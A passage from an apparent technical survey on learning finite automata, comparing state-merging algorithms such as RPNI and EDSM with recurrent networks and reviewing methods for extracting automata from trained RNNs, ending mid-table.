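It then goes through the states, starting with those reached by the shortest strings, and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept. A merged state may have two transitions on the same symbol. In a step called folding, the algorithm restores determinism by merging the two states that these transitions lead to, and repeats this until no such pair is left. If folding puts an accepted and a rejected string in the same state, the algorithm undoes the whole merge. A state that cannot merge with any kept state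 is also kept.

| Attempted merge | What folding brings together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with start | 01 and 1, both accepted | merge |
| 1 with start | 11 (rejected) and 1 (accepted) | undo, keep 1 |
| 10 with start | 101 (rejected) and 1 (accepted) | undo |
| 10 with 1 | 101 and 11, both rejected | merge |
| 11 with start | nothing further | merge |

The two remaining states have the same transitions as the odd-parity automaton. The start state rejects because it now contains the rejected string 11.

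The same procedure fails on a slightly different sample. If the accepted string 10 replaces the rejected string 101, nothing prevents the algorithm from merging 10 with the start state, which then becomes accepting. The rejected string 11 can no longer merge with the start state, so it becomes a third state. The resulting automaton labels all four training strings correctly, but it accepts every string without two 1s in a row instead of recognising odd parity.

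### From breadth-first merging to evidence

In 1973 Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin proved that a simple state-merging algorithm finds the smallest consistent automaton if the sample contains every string up to a given length. In 1992 José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which does not need a complete sample.

Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017) summarise Oncina and García's results in *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*. Every regular language has a characteristic sample, a finite set of accepted and rejected strings such that RPNI produces the minimal automaton from any correctly labelled sample that includes it. RPNI's running time grows at most as the cube of the sample size, and the size of the characteristic sample is at most polynomial in the size of the automaton. For the procedure in the table above, the four original strings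 are a characteristic sample for odd parity, because adding more correctly labelled strings would not change which merges succeed. An experimenter cannot use the theorem to tell whether a given sample is characteristic, since that depends on the unknown automaton.

Random samples usually leave out most short strings. In *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, Lang (1992) found that state merging could still learn approximately correct automata from such samples when the automata were also random. Lang used Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm, which tries merges in breadth-first order. This order helps because states near the root have the largest subtrees and so usually have the most labels to compare.

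Rodney Price's evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), described in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998), scores each merge directly by the evidence for it. Whenever folding brings together k labelled states whose labels agree, the merge earns k − 1 points, because the first label has nothing to be compared with. Any conflict rules the merge out. The algorithm performs the highest-scoring merge first. Colin de la Higuera, Oncina and Enrique Vidal had earlier proposed ordering merges by evidence, but their method counted labels that could not test the merge because they had no counterpart on the other side.

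EDSM infers the odd-parity automaton from the sample on which the breadth-first procedure failed. Merging 10 with the start state scores 0 because there are no labels to compare, while merging 10 with 1 scores 1 because both strings are accepted. EDSM therefore merges 10 with 1.

### Why the worst case is hard and random automata are not

In 1978 Mark Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a set of labelled strings and a number k, whether some DFA with at most k states labels them all correctly. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth announced in 1989, and published with a full proof in 1993, that the problem stays hard even if a larger DFA is acceptable. If the smallest DFA consistent with the strings has n states, then for any fixed c, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than n^c states, unless P = NP.

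These theorems cover all samples, including those that lack the characteristic strings, so they are consistent with the guarantee for RPNI. They apply only to learners that must output an automaton, which excludes neural networks. But Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that merely predicting the labels can be as hard as breaking cryptosystems that experts believe to be secure. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* lists the problems involved, which include factoring certain large integers. Kearns and Valiant's result covers every efficient method of prediction, so networks have no theoretical advantage in the worst case.

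Random automata are easier because their states are easy to tell apart. If a coin flip decides whether each state accepts, every comparison of labels has about an even chance of exposing a wrong merge. Price used this to estimate how much evidence is enough. If each of t comparisons exposes a wrong merge with probability p, then all m merges are correct with a probability of about

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^m

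A common version of EDSM needs at most 65 merges to build a 64-state automaton over two symbols. If each comparison has a 1/2 chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons per merge give a 94% chance that every merge is correct, but five give only 13%. A theorem by Yoav Freund and others supports this explanation. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the transitions, as long as the state labels and training strings are random. In their setting, however, the learner sees a label after every symbol, not only at the end of the string.

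### The Abbadingo One competition

Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter organised Abbadingo One to test learners on larger automata and sparser data. They generated random automata with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. The strings were also random, with at most 15 symbols for the smallest automata and 21 for the largest. For each problem, participants labelled 1,800 new strings, and a score of at least 99% counted as a solution. The competition's website reported only whether an entry had passed, so nobody could improve an entry by trial and error on the test set.

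The table lists the number of training strings for each of the twelve official problems and the method that first solved it. Four other problems with denser data were for practice, because Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm could already solve them.

| States | Dense sample | Medium sample | Sparse sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478, beam search | 2,499, beam search | 1,521, EDSM with search |
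| 128 | 10,723, beam search | 7,553, beam search | 4,382, unsolved |
| 256 | 28,413, EDSM | 19,834, EDSM | 11,255, unsolved |
| 512 | 87,500, EDSM | 60,000, EDSM | 32,500, unsolved |

Hugues Juillé solved the first four problems with a parallel beam search, which develops many candidate solutions at once, but it was too slow for larger automata. Price then solved three of the large problems with EDSM. After talking to Price, Juillé wrote a similar program and used it to solve the remaining medium problem. He later solved the smallest sparse problem by adding a search over the first few merges. Price and Juillé shared the victory, Price for solving the 512-state automaton with 60,000 strings and Juillé for solving the 64-state automaton with 1,521.

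No neural network was the first to solve any of the problems. About 25 people submitted answers, but Lang and colleagues do not list the methods of those who failed, so it is unclear whether anyone entered a network. They criticise research on learning automata with neural networks for relying on "tiny benchmarks" such as Tomita's, which make it hard to judge how the methods scale.

After the competition, they ran EDSM and Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm on 1,000 new problems with about 64 states and 2,000 training strings each. The older algorithm reached 99% accuracy on 26 problems, and the best version of EDSM did so on 379. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still calls EDSM the state of the art for learning DFAs from a fixed set of examples.

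### The sizes that networks reached

Apart from Tomita's languages, the main experiments on second-order networks used random automata with ten states. The gap between these and the Abbadingo problems is larger than the difference in numbers of states. Lang and colleagues estimate that there are 2^n n^(2n)/(n − 1)! different automata with n states over two symbols. The minimum number of labels needed to single out one of them is the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is 58 for ten states, 542 for 64 and 5,862 for 512.

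Giles and colleagues also had plenty of data. They trained their networks on 1,000 strings, about 17 times the minimum, whereas Juillé solved the sparse 64-state problem with fewer than three times the minimum. Their experiment showed that a network could learn the grammar, but Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's 1973 method would probably have solved the same problem, because the training set included every string of up to eight symbols and the method's guarantee applies to complete sets like this.

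Giles, Bill Horne and Tsungnan Lin acknowledged in 1995 that networks had learned only automata too small for them to compete with existing methods of grammatical inference. They then trained a recurrent network to imitate machines with 256 and 512 states. These were finite memory machines, which produce an output after every symbol, based only on the current input and a fixed number of recent inputs and outputs. The network had no hidden state units. Delay lines supplied it with the recent inputs and outputs, so it did not have to learn what to remember.

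The number of states is a misleading measure of how complex these machines are. If nine earlier binary values determine the state, a machine can have 2^9 = 512 states, but it can be fully described by a table with 1,024 rows, one for each combination of those values and the current input. That table takes at most 1,024 bits, compared with 5,862 for a random automaton of the same size. Giles, Horne and Lin also chose machines that need little logic, so the descriptions could be much shorter. Their results show that a network can learn a machine with many states when a simple rule defines it, but not that it can learn an arbitrary automaton with 512 states.

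Clouse, Giles and colleagues, in *Representation and Induction of Finite State Machines using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, studied networks with delays but no feedback. These networks can represent only definite memory machines, whose output depends on recent inputs alone, so they cannot compute odd parity. A finite memory machine can compute it by using its previous output, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

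### Comparisons on the same data

Direct comparisons came much later, with mixed results. Avcu and colleagues compared RPNI with LSTMs and simple recurrent networks on six languages over a four-letter alphabet, each with a minimal automaton of 2 to 15 states. For each language, they used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings of up to 25 letters, then tested separately on new strings of similar length and on strings of 26 to 50 letters.

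RPNI found the exact automaton from 10 of the 18 training sets. In the table of results, at least one of the six kinds and sizes of network scored higher than RPNI on 10 of the 36 test sets, although the number given in the text is nine. RPNI had failed to identify the language in all of these cases. One of the six languages, which Wang and colleagues later used as well, has eight states and excludes strings that contain the scattered sequence abbaabba. The table gives the accuracy on the longer test strings for this language.

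| Training strings | RPNI | Best LSTM | Best simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.7% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 67.2% | 81.1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 80.2% | 90.9% |

On this language, the networks did better than the state-merging algorithms when data were insufficient, but they did not learn the exact rule when data were sufficient. The experiment probably understates what networks can do, because some did worse with more training data. On a language with only two states, the smallest LSTM's score fell from 85% with 1,000 training strings to 68% with 100,000. Stopping training earlier improved several of the poor results.

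A much larger comparison favoured the networks. In *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, Soubki and Heinz (2023) ran RPNI and EDSM on 1,140 languages that other researchers had used to test neural networks. Half of the test strings were valid, so guessing would score 50%. The last row shows EDSM after they added about 900 shorter strings to each training set.

| Learner | 1,000 strings | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings |
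|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 58.9% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| EDSM | 60.7% | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.8% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Two-layer LSTM | 68.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| EDSM with short strings added | 75.6% | 78.4% | 81.1% |

The original training strings all had at least 20 symbols, which severely handicaps state merging. Four letters give 1,024 possible five-letter sequences, so most strings in a sample of 1,000 have their own branch of the prefix tree after five or six symbols. Their labels are at least 20 symbols from the root, and different branches rarely contain the same long continuation, so the algorithm has very few labels to compare when it makes its early merges.

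EDSM did better with about 1,900 strings, some of them short, than with 100,000 long ones. Soubki and Heinz did not retrain the networks with the short strings, so these results don't show which method would do better on the enlarged sets. The comparison does show that the choice of training strings can matter more than their number, and that networks depend less than EDSM on short examples.

### Arguments for using networks anyway

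One argument for networks is that they tolerate mislabelled strings. A single wrong label can prevent RPNI from making a correct merge, leaving the automaton with more states than it should have. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco (2024) tested a recurrent network whose state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of an automaton. During training, the program gradually pushes the transition probabilities towards 0 or 1 until the network is a DFA. Umili and Capobianco compared this network with DFA-Inductor, an exact method that searches for the smallest automaton consistent with every label.

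With correct labels, both methods learned all seven Tomita languages. When Umili and Capobianco changed 1% of the training labels, their network still learned all seven, but DFA-Inductor ran out of memory on five and produced automata with 12 and 10 states for languages 1 and 2, which need two and three. The network also learned random automata of up to 30 states, at which size DFA-Inductor failed even without errors. (For these tests with correct labels, Umili and Capobianco averaged only the best five of ten runs of the network.)

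The experiment provides strong evidence against requiring a perfect fit, but little evidence about state merging, which it did not include. Some state-merging algorithms tolerate errors. Marc Sebban and Jean-Christophe Janodet published one for noisy data in 2003, and Alergia, from 1994, merges states if their statistics are similar enough. In *FlexFringe* (2022), Sicco Verwer and Christian Hammerschmidt report that automata learned by state merging detected anomalies in software logs better than a neural method did.

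Alergia can also merge states without rejected strings, which RPNI and EDSM need. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learned automata from records of AI agents' actions, which contain no examples of impossible behaviour. On retail customer-service tasks, RPNI's automaton still had 14,249 states at the two-minute time limit, whereas Alergia produced one with 25. Networks trained to predict the next symbol can also learn without rejected strings, as the Reber experiments showed.

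Networks have a clearer advantage when the inputs are continuous. State merging needs discrete symbols, so someone must first convert each sound or sensor reading into a symbol, and the learner cannot correct mistakes in that step. Umili and Capobianco added random noise to the numbers encoding the symbols in the Tomita training strings. Their network used the noisy numbers directly and lost accuracy more slowly as the noise increased than DFA-Inductor, which received the nearest symbol each time. Most grammar experiments of the 1990s gave their networks clean symbols, so they did not test this advantage.

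Networks are also not restricted to regular languages, and some learned to count. But this is a disadvantage when the language is regular, since several of Blair and Pollack's networks fitted Tomita's strings with languages that appeared to be non-regular. State merging is no longer limited to finite automata. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) extends it to automata with a counter, and *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) extends it to a class of context-free grammars. These methods still require the user to choose the type of machine before learning starts, whereas networks do not.

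The strongest reason to train networks on small grammars is to study the networks, and for this purpose it does not matter that another method learns the grammar better. State merging can even help, because if RPNI identifies a language from a training set, the set contains enough information to learn it, and a network's failure on the same set must have another cause. Avcu and colleagues used RPNI in this way to show that the errors their networks made on the abbaabba language, after training on 100,000 strings, did not come from a lack of data. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) combines the two methods by applying state merging to a trained network.

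Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks also merged states during training, but they started with longer strings, whereas RPNI starts with the shortest prefixes. The networks also lacked RPNI's check, which undoes a merge if two labels conflict.

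## Other ways to extract an automaton

The partition algorithm of Giles and colleagues lays a fixed grid over a network's state space and searches from cell to cell. Other researchers replaced the grid, the search or both. In a 2005 survey that also forms the first part of a doctoral thesis, Jacobsson identified four steps that most extraction methods share:

1. Divide the state space into a finite number of regions.
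2. Run the network on input strings to generate states and outputs.
3. Turn the observed moves between regions into transitions.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

There are two ways to generate the states. A search tries every symbol from every region it reaches, so the automaton is always deterministic and complete. However, it follows strings that never occur in the task, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. Sampling runs the network on a given set of strings and records the states it passes through. This limits the automaton to relevant states, but some transitions may be missing and others may conflict.

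### Clustering the state vectors

Several researchers replaced the grid with regions fitted to the recorded state vectors. Zeng and colleagues used k-means clustering, which starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They then searched by trying every symbol from each centre. The number of regions no longer depends on the number of state units, whereas even the coarsest grid has 1,024 cells for ten units. But the experimenter has to choose k, and each centre is an average that the network may never have produced.

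Tiňo and Šajda (1995) used a self-organising map, in which the centres are linked. Each state vector pulls the nearest centre towards itself and, less strongly, the centres linked to it. According to Jacobsson, they were the first to extract machines that give an output after each symbol.

Alquézar and Sanfeliu built a tree of clusters from the bottom up. They began with a prefix tree of the accepted and rejected training strings, and ran the network to obtain a state vector for each node. They repeatedly merged the two closest states until the next merge would cause an inconsistency. Their automata could classify a string as "unknown" as well as "accept" or "reject". In tests on a wide variety of regular languages, the extracted automata were on average significantly more accurate than the networks.

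### When one symbol leads to two places

With sampling, the same symbol may lead from one cluster to two different clusters. For example, the one-unit network from the section on stability should accept every string that contains a 1, but it forgets the 1 after twenty-five 0s. Suppose the clusters are the activations above and below 0.5, and the sample contains a 1 followed by twenty-five 0s. Each of the first twenty-four 0s leads from the upper cluster back to itself, and the last one leads from the upper cluster to the lower one.

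Manolios and Fanelli dealt with such conflicts by repeating the clustering from new random centres until they found a deterministic automaton, although this might never happen. In 1998 Schellhammer and colleagues kept only the more frequent transition. They also added a "rescue state" as the destination for any symbol that never occurred in a given state in the sample. For the one-unit network, keeping the more frequent transition gives the correct two-state automaton for the language, but hides the network's failure.

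Also in 1998, Tiňo and Vojtek extracted machines with transition probabilities. In the example, each 0 would preserve the 1 with probability 24/25. This shows that the 1 can be lost but misrepresents how. After ten 0s, the machine would retain the 1 only 66% of the time, while the network always does.

A third option is to split the upper cluster. Separating the last vector before the failure from the rest removes one conflict but creates another, because the vector before it now leads to a different cluster than the rest of its own cluster does. The splitting continues until each count of 0s from zero to 24 has its own state. With the rejecting state, this gives 26 states, and the automaton matches the network exactly.

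### Ignoring the state vectors

Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided dividing the state space. They pointed out that clustering takes a lot of computation, so researchers had limited either the number of clusters or the search. An automaton extracted under these limits might not match the network even on the training set.

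Their method uses only the network's outputs. It runs the trained network on every string up to a chosen length and gives the labelled strings to Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's state-merging algorithm, which is suited to complete samples. The labels come from the network rather than the true language, so the automaton should reproduce the network's errors.

In Vahed and Omlin's test on a randomly generated ten-state automaton, the method recovered the correct automaton more often than clustering methods did. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the prefix tree, but Jacobsson objects that the tree grows exponentially with string length. An alphabet of 26 letters already gives about 12 million strings of up to five letters. To detect the failure of the one-unit network, the method would need all strings of up to 26 symbols, about 134 million.

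### Jacobsson's criticisms of the field

Jacobsson counted eight techniques for dividing the state space and found no study that compared them for extraction. Almost no experiments compared searching with sampling, and Vahed and Omlin's paper seemed to be the only one that tested extraction methods against each other. Papers often failed to cite one another. The oldest algorithm, the grid search, was still the most widely used, but it was unclear whether this was because it worked best.

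The tests were also narrow. Most used small networks that accepted or rejected strings over two symbols. Jacobsson found no study that measured fidelity separately from accuracy. The two hardly differ when a network is almost perfect, but they conflict when it makes errors, because a faithful automaton has to make the same errors.

Like Kolen, Jacobsson also objected to grouping state vectors only by distance, and noted that vectors that behave alike may be far apart.

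### CrySSMEx

Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), divides the state space according to behaviour. It uses a fixed sample of the network's states, inputs and outputs, and works as follows:

1. Treat the whole state space as one state.
2. Count how often each symbol leads from each state to each output and next state.
3. Find the states from which the same symbol leads to different outputs or, if the outputs agree, to different next states.
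4. For each of these states, take the symbol with the most uncertain result. Label the recorded vectors by what followed that symbol, and split the region until the labels are separated.
5. Merge states that appear equivalent, and return to step 2 unless the machine is now deterministic.

Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. It is 0 when the result is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely results.

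Jacobsson demonstrates the method on a network with two hidden units. The network had learned Elman's letter-prediction task, in which the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" appear in random order.

| Round | States | What is still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | After i, the network predicts another i or a consonant; after u, another u or a consonant |
| 1 | 2 | The prediction after u |
| 2 | 2 | The next state after u |
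| 3 | 3 | Nothing |

The program splits on i first because its two results are equally likely, giving an entropy of 1 bit. After u, another u follows about two thirds of the time, which gives 0.92 bits. The next split produces three states, and the program merges two of them because they are equivalent. Three states are enough because the network only has to count up to three u's.

Merging is the least reliable part of the method, because the sample may not show what every symbol does in every state. CrySSMEx treats two states as compatible unless some continuation recorded from both gives different outputs. State A may therefore be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C are incompatible. To handle this, the original version merges only states that are compatible with exactly the same set of states. A later version, described in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for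 Natural Language Processing* by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, merges all three. A state with no recorded continuation is compatible with every other state, so under the later rule it would collapse the whole machine into one state.

In tests on 100 networks that had learned to predict strings of the form aⁿbⁿ up to n = 10, CrySSMEx always extracted a machine with 11 states. A grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to reproduce the same behaviour and gave between 25 and 70 states. When the sample contained only ten strings of each length instead of 200, splits and merges sometimes undid each other and the program looped. With longer strings, the machines for some networks seemed to grow without limit.

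The method also extracted a 19-state machine in six rounds from a network with 1,000 state units and over a million weights, for which a grid would be impossible. This was an easy case, because the weights were random and so small that the network depended almost entirely on its most recent inputs. With larger random weights, the program sometimes found no deterministic machine in a reasonable time.

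Jacobsson and colleagues then applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that had learned to predict the next word in sentences with relative clauses. They recorded the network's behaviour on 200 new sentences, on which it made no grammatical errors. After the first split, the extracted machine had five states, one for each type of word the network predicted. The machine did not distinguish cases where "that" should lead to a singular verb from those where it should lead to a plural one, although the network always got this right. Stopping CrySSMEx early therefore gives a readable machine, but it may lack an ability the network has.

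### Learning by queries

The next approach starts from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample.

Tomita's language 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, shows how L* works. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all valid, so the algorithm first proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts every string. If the counterexample is 000, one common version of L* then adds the endings of 000 to different beginnings and tests whether the resulting strings are valid.

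| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. Every other beginning, such as 1 or 001, repeats one of these four rows, so the algorithm proposes the correct four-state automaton.

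In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav use a trained network to answer the queries. A membership query is easy to answer because the program only has to run the network on the string. An equivalence query is probably intractable, so they approximate it by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one, extracted by dividing the network's state space.

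The division starts with a single region. The program searches the division as in the partition algorithm, while following the same strings through the proposed automaton. If one region corresponds to two different states of that automaton, some continuation must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The program runs the network on the strings that led to the region, each followed by that continuation. If the network classifies any of these extended strings differently from the proposed automaton, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it.

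This guarantees that the proposed automaton and the network really do disagree on every counterexample, and that the final automaton is never more complicated than the network's language requires. The final automaton may still differ from the network, because the proposed automaton and the second one can match each other while both are wrong about the network.

Weiss and colleagues recovered each of the seven Tomita languages from LSTM and GRU networks in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states, and extraction recovered exactly the intended language in 36 cases. On such networks, grid extraction with only two intervals per unit often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

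The method was also good at finding errors. An LSTM network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

Another network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. About 85 seconds later, the program found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11", so it rejected the automaton and continued. When time ran out, the program had an automaton with 118 states that agreed with the network on every training string. Omlin and Giles's rule would have accepted the earlier automaton, which also labelled all the training strings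 correctly.

L* has to account for every irregular error, which makes it slow on networks that have generalised badly. For the email network, it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and it could not finish another within the time limit. The failure still shows that the network had not learned a simple rule, but the automaton is useless as a description of what the network had learned.

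### Merging states by their vectors

William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, returned to prefix trees. They ran a trained network on a few hundred strings of ten symbols and stored its answer and state vector after every prefix. They then merged two nodes of the tree if their answers matched and their vectors had a cosine above 0.99, and minimised the resulting automaton. The experimenter doesn't have to choose the number of states or answer equivalence queries.

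The threshold makes sense if training has driven every unit close to 1 or −1. Two such vectors with 100 units that differ in one unit have a cosine of 0.98, so the program keeps them separate. A lower threshold can merge vectors that should stay separate. With a threshold of 0.5, the automaton for Tomita's language 2 accepted only the empty string.

Even though the program merges only nodes with the same label, the automaton can disagree with the network on some extraction strings, contrary to what Merrill and Tsilivis say. This is because the program does not check the strings' continuations as RPNI does. If it merges the nodes for 0 and 1, and the network accepts 01 but rejects 11, a 1 leads from the merged state to both an accepting and a rejecting state, so the automaton is nondeterministic and accepts both strings. A strict threshold makes such conflicts less likely, since nearly identical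 vectors usually lead to nearly identical results.

They tested the method on Elman-type networks with 100 units, using 300 strings for each extraction. Over five random samples per language, it found the correct automaton every time for Tomita's languages 1 to 6 and three times for language 7, where its accuracy averaged 99.6%. A k-means method with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six languages but scored only 57% on language 7.

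Longer training made extraction easier even when it no longer improved the network's accuracy. For language 6, a network was perfect on the development set after two epochs, but extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after two. The number of states before minimisation also tended to fall. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the units towards their limits, so vectors for the same state become almost identical. Their experiment did not isolate the cause, but this explanation fits Manolios and Fanelli's finding that longer training can make networks more stable.

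### Assumptions, costs and stopping rules

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Vectors in the same cell behave alike | Up to q^N cells | No new cells appear |
| k-means with search | Nearby vectors behave alike, and k is large enough | Repeating the extraction for different values of k | No new clusters appear |
| Vahed and Omlin | Short strings reveal every state | Labelling all strings up to the chosen length | No merges remain |
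| CrySSMEx | The sample covers the behaviour of interest | Repeated splitting, sometimes without limit | The machine is deterministic |
| Weiss and colleagues | A small automaton can describe the network | Accounting for each irregular error | Both automata agree, or time runs out |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Vectors for the same state point in nearly the same direction | Comparing pairs of nodes in the prefix tree | No merges remain |

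All these methods can miss behaviour that appears only on strings they never try, and their stopping rules do not detect this. In the one-unit network, for example, a single 0 after a 1 leaves the activation in the upper region, so a search records a loop and stops there. The check used by Weiss and colleagues would therefore accept the two-state automaton. CrySSMEx would detect the ambiguity, but only if the experimenter had included a long enough run of 0s in the sample.

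## Whether extracted automata explained the networks

Some researchers extracted automata to recover the grammar behind the training strings, and could discard the network afterwards. Others wanted to know what the network itself had learned. An automaton that matches the grammar well can describe the network badly if the network makes errors.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, judge extracted rules by three standards, adapted from a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Accuracy is how well the rules perform on test data, fidelity is how closely they imitate the network, and comprehensibility is roughly how short and readable they are.

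Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. When there are only two possible answers, a network and an automaton disagree on a string exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network errs on a share e_N of the strings, the automaton on a share e_A, and both on a share b, they disagree on a share

d = e_N + e_A − 2b

A network and its extracted automaton disagree about whether a string is grammatical when exactly one of them is wrong. The share of strings on which they disagree is therefore at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. On strings of 1,000 symbols, Omlin and Giles's networks erred on 4.59% and the extracted automata on 0.02%. The two therefore disagreed on between 4.57% and 4.61% of the strings, and fidelity, the share on which they agreed, was about 95.4%.

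The correct automaton for a language has a fidelity equal to the network's accuracy, which was 95.41% here. Anyone who already knew the grammar could therefore have matched the extracted automata's fidelity without looking at the networks. The automata reproduced at most one in 230 of the networks' errors, so they gave almost no information about how these networks differed from perfect ones.

Class imbalance can also inflate fidelity. If a network and an automaton each accept 1% of all strings, they agree on at least 98%, even if they never accept the same string. Counting how many of the network's errors the automaton reproduces is more informative.

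The 2017 experiments by Wang and colleagues include more extreme cases. The table gives scores for second-order networks and their extracted automata on 200-symbol strings, at the latest point in training that the article lists for each Tomita language.

| Language | Network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.0078 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
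| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The article calls these figures classification errors, but they are almost certainly F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of accepted strings that are valid with the share of valid strings that the machine accepts, and 1 is perfect. A machine that accepts everything would score 0.67 on language 5 and 0.5 on language 6, which are exactly the scores of the unsuccessful automata from earlier in training. (The test sets must also have contained more valid strings than the natural proportions that the article describes, because a natural sample of this length would contain none for languages 1, 2, 4 and 7.)

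Language 1 has only one valid string of length 200, so a network with a score above zero must have accepted it. A score of 0.0044 then means that only about one in 450 of the strings it accepted was valid. The automaton rejected all the invalid ones. It describes the language perfectly, but it predicts very poorly how the network classifies long strings.

### Treating errors as noise

An automaton that leaves out a network's errors may still explain part of its behaviour, just as physicists describe a pendulum without friction and add friction later. A researcher could describe a network as an automaton whose states drift. The automaton would explain the network's answers on short strings, and the drift would explain its failures on long ones.

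This defence works only if the errors come from drift. In Omlin and Giles's experiment, disagreement between networks and automata rose from about 0.8% on strings of up to 15 symbols to 4.6% at 1,000, which fits the defence fairly well. But the network that Weiss and colleagues found accepting "aca11" made its error on a string of only five symbols. The simple automaton for the intended language omits something that this network had learned.

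Even when drift causes a network to fail on long strings, the automaton does not show how long a string must be before the network fails. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the grammar, but an engineer deciding whether a network is safe to use on strings of 500 symbols needs to know that length more than the grammar.

### English sentences and exchange rates

Most extraction experiments used artificial languages whose automata the experimenters already knew. Lawrence, Giles and Fong (2000) applied extraction to English in *Natural Language Grammatical Inference with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, using only examples on which native speakers' judgments are clear. The networks had none of the innate linguistic knowledge that Noam Chomsky's theory attributes to people.

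Lawrence and colleagues compared four recurrent designs. Elman's design and the fully recurrent design of Williams and Zipser learned an appropriate grammar, but only after several changes to the training procedure that helped gradient descent converge. They then investigated extracting finite automata from the networks.

They also point out that finite-state models cannot represent the hierarchical structure of natural language. An automaton extracted from such a network can therefore only approximate English. It also cannot show whether the network has the same limit, because extraction produces a finite automaton whatever the network does. To find out, an experimenter would have to test both on sentences with increasingly deep embedding and see whether the network still answers correctly after the automaton fails.

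Giles, Lawrence and Ah Chung Tsoi applied extraction to daily foreign exchange rates in *Noisy Time Series Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Grammatical Inference* (2001). They converted the daily changes into a few symbols and trained recurrent networks to predict whether a rate would rise or fall the next day. The error rate across five exchange rates was 47.1%, or about 40% excluding low-confidence predictions. The extracted automata were often fairly simple, and some of their rules resembled familiar market behaviour, such as following a trend or expecting a reversal.

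These rules are easier to read than a table of weights, but it is hard to know how much they explain about the network. Suppose an automaton records only whether the rate last rose or fell. Unless it always makes the same prediction, it must predict either the same direction again or the opposite one, so it will look like trend following or reversal whatever the network has learned. There was also no known grammar to compare the automaton with. A predictor that is right 53% of the time makes so many errors that the automaton's accuracy is weak evidence of how closely it matches the network. Measuring that match would require comparing their outputs string by string.

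### What automata revealed about sentence networks

Frank and Jacobsson used extraction to find out why one network generalised better than another. Both were echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. Each had 100 recurrent units and learned to predict the next word in 5,000 sentences built from 26 words. One network's input weights reflected how often words occurred next to each other in the training sentences, so similar words had similar weights. The other network had the same input weights in random order.

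In the training sentences, male nouns such as "boys" were never subjects and female nouns were never objects. The 2,700 test sentences, which had the form "boys like girls that men see", reversed these roles. To build the automata, Frank and Jacobsson recorded both networks on these sentences and on 2,700 others with the training roles. They reduced each prediction to one of five categories: noun, verb, preposition, "that" or end of sentence.

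CrySSMEx, the method that splits and merges states according to their behaviour, gave very different results for the two networks:

| | Ordered input weights | Shuffled input weights |
|---|---|---|
| States after the first round | – | 3 |
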